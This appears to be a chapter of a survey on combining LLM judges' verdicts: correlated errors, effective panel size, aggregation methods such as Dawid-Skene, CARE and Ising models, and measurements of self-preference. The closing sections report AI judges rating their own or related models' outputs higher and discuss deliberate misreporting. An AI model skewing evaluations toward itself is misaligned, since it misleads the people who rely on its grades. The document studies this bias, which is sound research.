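Different measures can rank the same methods in opposite orders. With GPT-4o on the 1–99 scale, Wang and colleagues found that the rounded mean picked the winner on MT-Bench more often than the most likely score did (82.7% against 78.4%). But its predictions were further from the share of people who preferred a reply, with a squared error of 0.182 against 0.158. The rounded mean produces more outright winners, including on pairs where people were divided.

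The same thing happened to the four judges on single chatbot turns in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*.

| Judge | Exact accuracy | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation with people's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 56.2% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Luna | 57.7% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | 59.5% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemini | 60.6% | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Gemini ranks first by exact accuracy and last by rank correlation, and Jev the reverse. With only 75 turns, some of these differences may be due to chance. On the assistant replies, always giving the same label without reading the outputs had an exact accuracy of 60.0%, higher than any of the four judges.

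The mean's small lead in *ROPOLL* when nothing was broken is partly a result of scoring by RMSE, which favors the mean because the mean minimizes squared error. An evaluator who needs correct pass-or-fail decisions should compare the rules on those decisions instead.

Agreement also depends on whether the reference label comes from one person or a majority vote. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people labeled each text. Replacing individual language models with their majority vote raised agreement with individual people by 0.07 on average, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Replacing the individual people with their majority label raised agreement with individual models by 0.08. The two changes helped about equally because each vote removed some of one side's random errors.

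This makes it easy to overrate AI judges. A study may compare how well a judge agrees with the combined label of several people to how well two individuals agree with each other. The second figure is lower partly because both individuals make random errors. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that such comparisons often made AI judges, including methods that combine several AI raters, seem to match or beat people. With a matched human baseline, people did better overall on all three of its benchmarks.

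## When judges make the same mistakes

In the rubric grading from the last section, the other judges repeated nearly all of one judge's most confident errors. But the usual argument for large panels assumes that judges repeat one another's errors no more often than they would by chance.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet gave this argument a mathematical form in 1785. An odd number of judges choose between two labels, and each judge is right with the same probability. Their errors are independent, so one judge's error on an item doesn't make another's more likely. If each judge is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

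Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

| Each judge is right | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
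| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

The last row shows that extra judges do harm when each is wrong more often than right.

The theorem also applies to the median on an ordinal scale, which is a majority vote on each yes-or-no question about the level.

Now suppose that the same judges are all wrong on the same 20% of the items. On the other 80%, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%. The majority vote of three such judges is right 76.6% of the time, only slightly less than before. But adding more judges can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because every new judge is also wrong on that 20%.

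### The effective number of judges

A simple formula estimates how much information correlated judges provide. Let σ² be the variance of each judge's error, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The variance of the average error of k judges is

(1/k²) [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/k) [1 + (k − 1)r].

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the judges' own variances, and the second from the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different judges. With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

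n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The effective number of judges is k if r is 0, but only 1 if r is 1, because all the judges then make identical errors. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling.

| Correlation r | 3 judges | 9 judges | 21 judges | Ceiling, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
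| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.4, going from three judges to 21 costs seven times as much and adds less than one effective judge.

The error can be the distance from the right label, or 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The studies below use the second definition, which treats a near miss on an ordinal scale like any other error.

### Nine judges and 100 people per item

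Guneet Kohli of Apple applied the formula in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven makers labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. People agreed relatively well on a third of the pairs, moderately on another third and least on the rest.

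The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The majority label was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best judge, Qwen3-32B, and an average of 67.5% across the judges.

Kohli repeated the test on three more datasets. In the last two, the judges had only two options.

| Task | Effective judges | Panel | Best judge | Prediction for independent judges |
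|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible hypothesis (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two replies (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation. For the first dataset, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label when a given label was right, separately for three levels of human disagreement. The simulation then drew the nine votes independently at those rates. Kohli calls the difference between the simulated accuracy and the panel's actual accuracy the Condorcet gap. In the first row it is 22.0 percentage points.

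The shared mistakes are also visible in individual items. On the first dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. An evaluator who treats a unanimous panel as practically certain therefore greatly underestimates the chance of error.

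Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' answers all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different makers helped very little. The error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same maker and 0.39 between judges from different makers. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different makers, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each maker, the effective number fell to 1.93. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro alone raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, although its own accuracy was about average.

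Kohli also estimated that ten people would provide 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 effective judges on the three datasets with human labels. By the formula, these estimates correspond to error correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, far lower than the models' 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33.

However, these panels were simulated. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from those the 100 people had given. The comparison also favours people because their most common label is right by definition. If most people misread a pair, their misreading becomes the reference label, and any model that read the pair correctly counts as wrong. The result is evidence that models share departures from the human majority, but we can't tell from it how often people share mistakes.

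### Ambiguous items

Suppose 45 people chose "neither" for a pair of sentences, 40 chose "implies" and 15 chose "contradicts". If all nine models choose "implies", the calculation counts nine shared errors, although 40 of the 100 people also chose "implies". Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most. On average, 35.3% of people had given the panel's wrong answer to those 51 pairs.

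Ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, though. Kohli recalculated the effective number for the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, and it rose only to 2.67. On RewardBench, where the right answer doesn't come from a vote among 100 people, the effective number was even lower than on the sentence pairs.

It is harder to determine how much of the gap comes from some items being difficult. Kohli attributes 6.8% of the gap on the first dataset to difficulty when using three levels of human disagreement, and 13.5% when using ten. A measure of how difficult each pair is for language models, rather than for humans, would presumably explain much more, because models tend to be wrong together on items that are difficult for all of them. Whether the shared errors come from difficulty matters for understanding the models, but the panel's verdict is equally wrong either way.

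### The same effective number with different accuracy

The formula for the effective number of judges describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't determine the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose nine judges choose between two labels, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The formula gives an effective number of 2.14, but the accuracy of their majority depends on how their errors are distributed across items.

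| How the errors are distributed | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All judges are wrong on 14.6% of items, and each is right 82% of the time on the rest | 84.3% |
| All judges are right on 48.3% of items, and each is right 42% of the time on the rest | 64.3% |

Voting raises accuracy by 14 points in the first case. In the second, it lowers accuracy by almost six points, because each judge is more likely to be wrong than right on about half of the items. On those items, Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority vote is wrong more often than a single judge. To know whether voting helps, an evaluator needs to know how many items most of the judges get wrong, which the average correlation doesn't show.

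The ceiling of 1/r also assumes that each new judge is as correlated with the others as the existing judges are, so a model with unusual errors could take a panel past it. Kohli calculates that lowering the average correlation to 0.20 would raise the effective number of judges in a panel of nine from 2.2 to 3.5.

### A panel that beat its best member

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built a panel that had nearly the same correlation but outperformed all its members. Their judges checked 12,726 artificial product listings in Spanish, French, Italian and German. Each judge read a listing and a claim such as "colour: silver", then decided whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 configurations.

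The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The majority vote was right on 95.2% of the listings, and the best single configuration was right on 92.1%.

Adding models improved accuracy more than adding prompts. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for one model under two prompts and 0.34 for two different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

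However, the reference labels favour the panel. The program that wrote the listings had already given each one a label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review if the panel's majority matched it. This happened for 88.9% of the listings, and an expert decided the other 11.1%. On most listings, the panel was therefore automatically counted as right and any judge that disagreed with it as wrong.

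An expert audited 400 accepted labels and overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts and 12 of the 300 others. Weighted by how common the two kinds are, these results imply that the panel was wrong on about 2.4% of the accepted listings, or 2.1% of all listings. This rough correction lowers the panel's accuracy from 95.2% to about 93.1%.

The best configuration's accuracy would also change, by an unknown amount. To match the panel, it would have to be right on roughly three quarters of the accepted listings that the panel got wrong. That seems unlikely for a judge that usually agrees with the majority, so the panel probably did beat its best member, though perhaps by less than three points.

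The two studies are compatible because majority accuracy can differ even when the correlation is similar. On the sentence pairs, many of which divide people, the majority was wrong 28% of the time. On the product listings, most judges were right about nearly everything, and their errors were scattered enough for voting to remove some.

Other comparisons have been less favourable to panels over their best members. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible panels of three from the five small models that were best at judging whether answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone. Letting the judges debate never produced higher accuracy than the strongest debater had alone.

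*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on answering legal questions, not on judging answers. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Weighting judges by their estimated accuracy

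If judges differ in accuracy but make independent errors, the best rule is a weighted vote. On binary labels, a judge who is right with probability p, whichever label is correct, gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). Judges who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first outvotes the other two together.

The evaluator needs to know each judge's accuracy to set these weights. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates accuracy without reference labels. A program can start by treating the majority label on each item as the right one. For each of these provisional labels, it then measures how often each judge gave that label and how often the judge gave each of the others. It uses those rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be right on each item, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

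Shared errors can mislead this method badly. Suppose three judges always agree with one another and are right 60% of the time, while two independent judges are each right 80% of the time. The three identical judges always form the majority, so the program starts by treating their labels as the truth. It then estimates that they never make mistakes, and this estimate doesn't change. The verdict is right 60% of the time, less often than either independent judge alone.

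On Kohli's four datasets, replacing majority vote with Dawid-Skene changed accuracy by −1.3, −0.1, +0.8 and 0.0 points. The 0.8-point gain, on AlphaNLI, closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weighting judges by their accuracy on human-labeled items added at most 0.2 points. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges were less stable, closing 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowering accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

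### Modelling how judges depend on each other

Newer methods try to estimate the dependence between judges and correct for it. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from the physics of magnets. Let xⱼ be 1 if judge j passes an output and 0 if it fails it. For outputs of a given true quality, good or bad, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

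exp(Σ hⱼxⱼ + Σ wⱼₗxⱼxₗ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The number hⱼ represents judge j's own tendency to pass such outputs. The number wⱼₗ represents the extra tendency of judges j and l to pass the same ones.

If the pairwise numbers are the same for good and bad outputs, the best rule is still a weighted vote. If they differ, whether two judges agree is also evidence of which label is right. A conference poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues gives an example with three judges, two of whom tend to agree when one label is right and disagree when the other is.

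Suppose judges B and C give the same label to 90% of bad outputs but only 20% of good ones, and each passes half of the bad outputs and half of the good ones. Judge A is right 60% of the time, independently of B and C. If A fails an output while B and C pass it, the majority verdict is a pass. But this pattern has probability 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for a bad output and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 for a good one. If good and bad outputs are equally common, an output with this pattern is almost seven times as likely to be bad as good.

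Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in some cases, a rule that assumes independence keeps a fixed error rate however many judges it has, while the best rule's error rate falls towards zero. The proof constructs such cases but doesn't show how common they are. They also test the idea in experiments with six current models as judges.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
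| Does the passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is the summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These are large gains over majority voting, though the comparison doesn't include the best single judge. The model also needs many items, because the number of pairs grows quickly as judges are added. With six judges, it estimates 42 numbers for the two kinds of output, and with 20 judges it estimates 420. The experiments in the table used 1,000 to 3,000 items without reference labels.

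On toxic comments, the estimated dependence between two judges averaged 0.44 to 0.57 when they came from the same maker and 0.30 when they came from different makers. On summaries, the two DeepSeek models were slightly less dependent on each other than judges from different makers were. Mixing makers reduces dependence in most of these comparisons, but only partly.

### Separating quality from a shared bias

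*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a few hidden factors influence many judges at once. One factor is the quality of the output, and others might be its length or style. The method measures which judges' scores rise and fall together over many items. It separates direct links between particular judges from influences on most of the panel, and treats the strongest general influence as quality. It gives more weight to judges whose scores follow that influence closely.

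Zhao and colleagues compared this method with simpler rules on six datasets with numeric scores, using panels of models with at most 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average distance from the reference score, so lower numbers are better. The scales differ between rows.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Mean | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 31.15 | 33.66 | 27.63 |
| FeedbackQA | 0.822 | 0.830 | 0.730 |
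| Review-5K | 2.608 | 2.274 | 1.957 |
| Summarize | 1.417 | 1.394 | 1.325 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.623 |
| Yelp | 0.923 | 1.037 | 0.694 |

The mean beat the majority vote on three datasets and lost to it on the other three, and CARE beat both on all six. CARE's headline error reduction of up to 26.8% is relative to the majority vote on UltraFeedback, and the reduction relative to the mean on the same dataset is 9%. An earlier version of the paper, *From Many Voices to One*, reported a reduction of up to 25.15%.

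The method has two versions for binary labels and pairwise preferences. One beat the majority vote on all six datasets, but the other did worse than the majority on three of them. Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote on three datasets, but on two datasets about the safety and quality of chatbot replies, its accuracy was about 55%, compared with 70% for the majority.

CARE also reduced one kind of error that judges clearly share. They sometimes accept an empty answer that only sounds like the start of a solution. When the whole answer was "Thought process:", the majority vote accepted it 67% of the time and CARE never did. For an answer that just announced step-by-step reasoning, CARE lowered the rate only from 57% to 39%.

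The method fails if the strongest factor the judges share isn't quality. *LLMAdBench* provides a plausible example. People favored placing an unlabeled advertisement late in a chatbot's answer, but seven of the eight AI judges favored placing it after the end. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end position 69% of its total preference over four positions, compared with 28% for people. A method that relies only on what the judges share could end up measuring this preference instead of quality. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor.

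### Whether these results conflict

Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges and that better aggregation can't solve it, but the reported gains of CARE and the Ising model suggest that better aggregation can help a good deal. Much of the disagreement disappears once the same methods are compared. Kohli tested Dawid-Skene and accuracy weights, which assume independent errors, but not CARE or an Ising model. In the Ising experiments, a weighted vote that assumes independent errors also gained only one to three points over the majority.

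The studies also measure success differently. Kohli measures progress towards the accuracy predicted for independent judges, which may be unattainable, whereas the other two studies measure improvement over simple rules. A method can remove a quarter of the majority vote's error and still leave the panel far below the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

Kohli argues that no weighting can get a third independent opinion out of 2.2 effective judges, and that this limit also applies to CARE. But the effective number depends only on the average correlation, not on the pattern of votes, which identified the bad output in the example with judges B and C.

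Kohli's own figures leave some room for a better aggregation rule. On the first dataset, the panel was wrong on 280 pairs, but the judges were unanimous on only 29 of them. No rule that uses only the labels can correct those 29 without making some correct verdicts wrong, because the labels look the same as on the 290 pairs where the judges were unanimously right. The judges were divided on the other 251, so another rule might have done better there, except on the 22 where every judge gave a wrong label, though not all the same one.

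Running CARE and an Ising model on the votes from Kohli's experiment would show how much of this possible improvement they can achieve. Until someone does, the evidence supports trying such methods when an evaluator has many items and some human labels to check the result. The evaluator should also use those labels to test the best single judge, which on three of the four datasets beat every rule Kohli tried.

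### Two readings of the Thai bar rules

All of these methods assume that each item has one right label. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines answers where qualified people disagree about the right label. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 exam answers from 0 to 10. All of them also had the question, the official grading rules and the model answer.

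The rules score both whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0–1 with unusable reasoning, 5–6 with acceptable reasoning and 7–8 with good reasoning. A wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2–4, which is more than a correct one with unusable reasoning. A score of 1 can represent two quite different answers, and the scores don't rank answers on a single scale of legal quality.

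Three of the answers reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive legal provision, an exception for people who act in good faith. The rules don't specify how to grade that omission. Examiner A considered the reasoning almost unusable, while examiners B and C considered it good or nearly good. The table also gives the scores of three leading AI judges, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

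| Answer | Examiners A, B, C | Mean | Median | Three AI judges | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 7, 8 | 5.33 | 7 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 | 5.67 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1, 7, 7 | 5.00 | 7 | 7, 5.5, 7 | 6.50 | 7 |
| 3 | 2, 6, 6.5 | 4.83 | 6 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 | 5.67 | 5.5 |

The median of the examiners' scores reflects B and C's reading and not A's. The mean is about 5, a score that no examiner gave and that matches neither reading. If the pass mark were 5, the median would pass all three answers, while A's scores alone would fail all three. The mean would pass the first two and fail the third, although all three omit the same provision.

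A change of examiner can also move the median more than the mean. If one of the two lenient examiners had shared A's reading, the scores might have been 1, 1 and 7 instead of 1, 7 and 7. The median would have dropped from 7 to 1, and the mean from 5 to 3. The mean depends on how many examiners took each reading, but a reader can't work out that split from the mean alone, because three scores of 5 also have a mean of 5. Of these options, only reporting the separate scores shows that there were two readings.

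The AI judges didn't divide in the same way. Akarajaradwong and colleagues classify 22 of the 26, including large and small models from many makers, as close to B and C because each gave the three answers an average score of at least 5. Three others averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A. It scored the answers 5.5, 1 and 0.5, following the strict reading on the last two but not the first, so none of the 26 reproduced A's reading consistently.

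The classification is somewhat generous. B and C gave these answers between 6 and 8, but only 16 of the 26 AI judges had an average in that range. On the first answer, the three leading judges all identified the missing provision and gave a 5.5 or 6, middle scores that no examiner gave. Their mean of 5.67 is close to the examiners' mean of 5.33, so an evaluator who compared only the means would see good agreement and miss the dispute among the examiners.

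The study is small, with only three disputed answers, all to one question, and A's reading is the minority only because two of the three examiners took the other side. It doesn't show that the AI judges were wrong, but it does show how agreement within a panel can be misleading. Over all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the three leading AI judges and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73, so nearly all of the AI judges' apparent advantage in consistency came from the answers that split the examiners but not the AI judges.

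Akarajaradwong and colleagues also point out that the usual way of choosing a judge would make this worse. An evaluator who picks the model that agrees best with the examiners' combined scores will tend to reject any model that reads the rules as A does. A panel chosen this way would contain several models with the majority reading and none with the minority reading.

Changing the aggregation rule for such a panel wouldn't reveal the dispute. Averaged over the three answers, the 26 AI judges' scores have a mean of 6.17 and a median of 6.25, while the examiners' scores have a mean of 5.06 and a median of 6.67. Using the median instead of the mean raises the AI panel's result by only 0.08 points, compared with 1.6 points for the examiners.

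## When a judge has a stake in the result

The shared mistakes described above can affect any candidate, but some errors depend on who made the candidate. Many of the strongest judges come from companies whose models are also candidates, so a panel often includes a judge that grades its own outputs or those of a related model.

### Interest, favour and deliberate misreporting

A judge's maker has a commercial interest in a good rank for its own models. That interest can influence the people who choose the judges, the prompt and the aggregation rule. Verga and colleagues worked at Cohere and put a Cohere model on their panel. ZhipuAI helped develop *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for correcting judges' bias, and three of the ten models ranked in its tests are from ZhipuAI. Such connections deserve disclosure, but they aren't evidence that a result is wrong.

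A judge may overrate its own outputs (self-preference) or outputs from the same maker or model family (family preference). This can be unintentional, occurring simply because the judge rates text like its own more highly. Several studies have measured these biases, and the results differ widely between judges.

Deliberate misreporting means giving a false label to change the ranking. There is good evidence that people do this. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys contests in which competitors judge one another. In one study, employees gave coworkers lower grades when competing with them for promotion. In another, entrepreneurs slanted their reports in favour of friends and family when loans were at stake.

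Measurements of favouritism in AI judges don't show an intention of this kind. In a medical study discussed below, judges favoured themselves slightly less when they were told which model had written each answer, although a judge trying to win would find that information useful. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls capable judges that favour themselves "Machiavellian", but its experiment shows only which answers the judges choose, not why.

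### Why favour is hard to tell from quality

Suppose a judge gives its maker's candidate an average label of 4.2 and the rival candidates 3.6, a gap of 0.6. The candidate may be better, or the judge may favour it. If unrelated judges give the same candidates 3.9 and 3.5, their gap is 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 is the estimated favouritism. Comparing gaps, rather than only the labels for the maker's candidate, keeps the judge's general severity out of the estimate.

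A judge's severity can't affect pairwise verdicts, because every judge divides one point between two outputs. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected pairwise verdicts from four families of openly available models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded text it had written, so the study measures only preference for outputs from the judge's own family.

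The table shows each family's support, meaning its average share of the point.

| Candidate family | Support from the related judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference between judges | Related judge's support for this family minus its support for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
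| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

The last column compares candidates within one judge, and across the four families its values correlate at 0.95 with the candidates' ability. Qwen was the strongest candidate and Yi the weakest, so the column makes Qwen's judge look very biased and Yi's perfectly fair. Comparing the judges on the same candidate shows that Yi's judge favoured its family as much as Qwen's did.

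The algebra is short. Write the support that judge j gives candidate c as 0.5 + b_c + g_jc, where b_c is the candidate's general strength and g_jc is the extra support from this particular judge. The extras add up to zero over the four judges and over the four candidates. For a family f, the two comparisons then come to

within one judge: (4/3)(b_f + g_ff),

between judges: (4/3) g_ff.

The candidate's strength b_f remains in the first expression and cancels in the second.

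Awuni and colleagues call the differences between judges "lifts". All four lifts are positive, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and averaging 6.7. A lift is slightly larger than the judge's own favour, because the other judges favour their families too. On average, the related judge gave a family 55.1% support and the others gave it 48.3%. If no judge favoured its own family, both figures would be 50%, so about 5 points of the lift come from the related judge and the rest from the others.

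The result could still reflect real quality that only the related judge recognises. Awuni and colleagues tested this with human verdicts on 248 of the pairs. Adding those verdicts to their statistical model hardly changed the estimated family effect (from 0.370 to 0.382 in log odds). This check is rough because the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled, but it provides no evidence that quality explains the effect.

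Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. The judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token (roughly, per word fragment) that they gave other text. Accounting for this difference reduced the effect by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity is the cause, because the same features could make a text more predictable to a judge and also lead the judge to favor it.

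### How much the composition of a panel matters

A lift of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps on many leaderboards. Awuni and colleagues looked at the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which ranks models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of a reference model. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models, which had a median of 1.09 points. A related judge with that lift would still add 2.2 points to the mean of a three-judge panel. The lift and AlpacaEval's win rate are different quantities, so comparing their sizes doesn't show that the ranks would change.

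Panel composition also affected individual verdicts. When one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel with one judge per family. Favouritism probably caused only some of these changes, since changing the judges at all alters some close verdicts. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. On its own, the Gemma judge disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of outcomes, largely because it tended to pick whichever response came first.

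Across all four judges, 55.4% of the pairs had a different winner when the order was reversed. The study counted these pairs as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any favouritism in them. Among the pairs with a consistent winner, the lift was 21.1 points. These pairs are a selected group, with more verdicts from the steadier judges, so 21.1 is not a better estimate. Still, the headline figure may well be too low.

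### Human scores as the reference

*Who Judges Matters* compares judges with one another. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compare each judge with people instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers, and three trained people graded the same answers. The study models a judge's score as

c_j + β_j h + s_j + f_F + error.

Here h is the average human score, c_j is the judge's general leniency, and β_j is how strongly the judge's scores follow human scores. The self-preference s_j applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family preference f_F applies only to answers by other models in its family.

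GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than their human ratings warranted, mainly for faithfulness to the source text. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, but so were the differences between candidates. On a scale with a maximum of 1, most average scores were above 0.90, and a difference of 0.02 between two leading models was about the size of the self-preference.

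The method depends on how well the human scores capture quality. If people miss part of a real difference between two models, the formula can count the missed part as favour. It can also count a preference for length as favour if a judge scores long answers higher than people do and also writes long answers. Controlling for length and replacing the human scores with those of unrelated AI judges left the main findings unchanged.

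Other studies also find judges that mark their own answers down. Yang and colleagues had 20 models choose between their own answer and another of nearly equal quality, as scored by two separate AI judges. They took how often each model chose its own answer and subtracted how often it preferred one particular answer when both came from other models. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to zero. Scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.2 3B's score near zero doesn't show that it is fair, because it almost never picked the same answer when the order of the two was swapped.

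A model's bias can change direction between studies. GPT-4o favoured itself in *Play Favorites*, but Zhang and colleagues found that it underrated its own answers by 38% on the Arena-Hard benchmark. A bias measured on one task is therefore weak evidence about the same judge's bias on another.

### Three measures that disagree

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 620 questions from practising physicians. Eight models answered every question. Each then scored all eight answers from 0 to 5 and ranked them from best to worst, without knowing which model had written each one. The study measured self-preference in three ways, shown here for five of the judges.

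| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked the same answer | Score compared with other judges' score for the same answer | Rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Terra nevertheless appears to be biased against its own answers when bias is measured by score. This is probably because Terra gives low scores in general, so it scores its own answers lower than other judges do but still ranks them near the top. The share of rivals that each judge ranked below itself suggests little self-preference in Qwen and a lot in Opus, but that share depends mainly on the quality of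 the judge's own answers. The judges as a group ranked Opus's answers first and Qwen's near the bottom.

The rank measure also has a limit, because no answer can rank higher than first. Opus gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.04, and the figures imply that the other judges gave them about 2.0. Opus's gap of 0.97 is therefore nearly the largest possible for answers this good, although it is only the fourth-largest among the eight judges.

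An evaluator should choose a measure of self-preference that fits the aggregation rule. If the panel averages ranks, the evaluator should check the ranks. If it averages scores, the evaluator should check how far a judge scores its own answer above the rival answers, and compare that gap with the gap in other judges' scores. Terra's −0.75 doesn't show this, because it combines any favour Terra gives its own answer with how severely Terra scores in general.

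Simple precautions did little to reduce self-preference. Removing the grading criteria left the average at 1.26 places, and revealing the authors' names lowered it by only 0.09. Many benchmarks already hide names, but these results suggest that hiding them can't be relied on to prevent self-preference. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed a blinded review by physicians, so the judge may have been right about its own work on some answers and the other seven wrong.

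### Tasks with an answer key

Judges seem to favour a result they have a stake in only when the task leaves room for taste. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into scientific papers and had AI systems review them. Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided whether each review had found each error. The judges had a record of the errors, so the task was close to looking up an answer.

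If judges favoured their relatives, the related judge would credit a review with more detections than the other two did. It credited 1.37 percentage points fewer on the astrophysics papers and 0.17 fewer on the machine-learning papers. Given the uncertainty, it could be crediting at most 0.7 points more than the others. Zubeldia and colleagues also looked at the 2–1 splits, where a related judge with no bias should be the lone dissenter a third of the time. It was the lone dissenter in 25.2% of the splits on astrophysics papers and 23.2% of those on machine-learning papers. When only one judge thought a review had found an error, that judge was the related one no more often than expected by chance.

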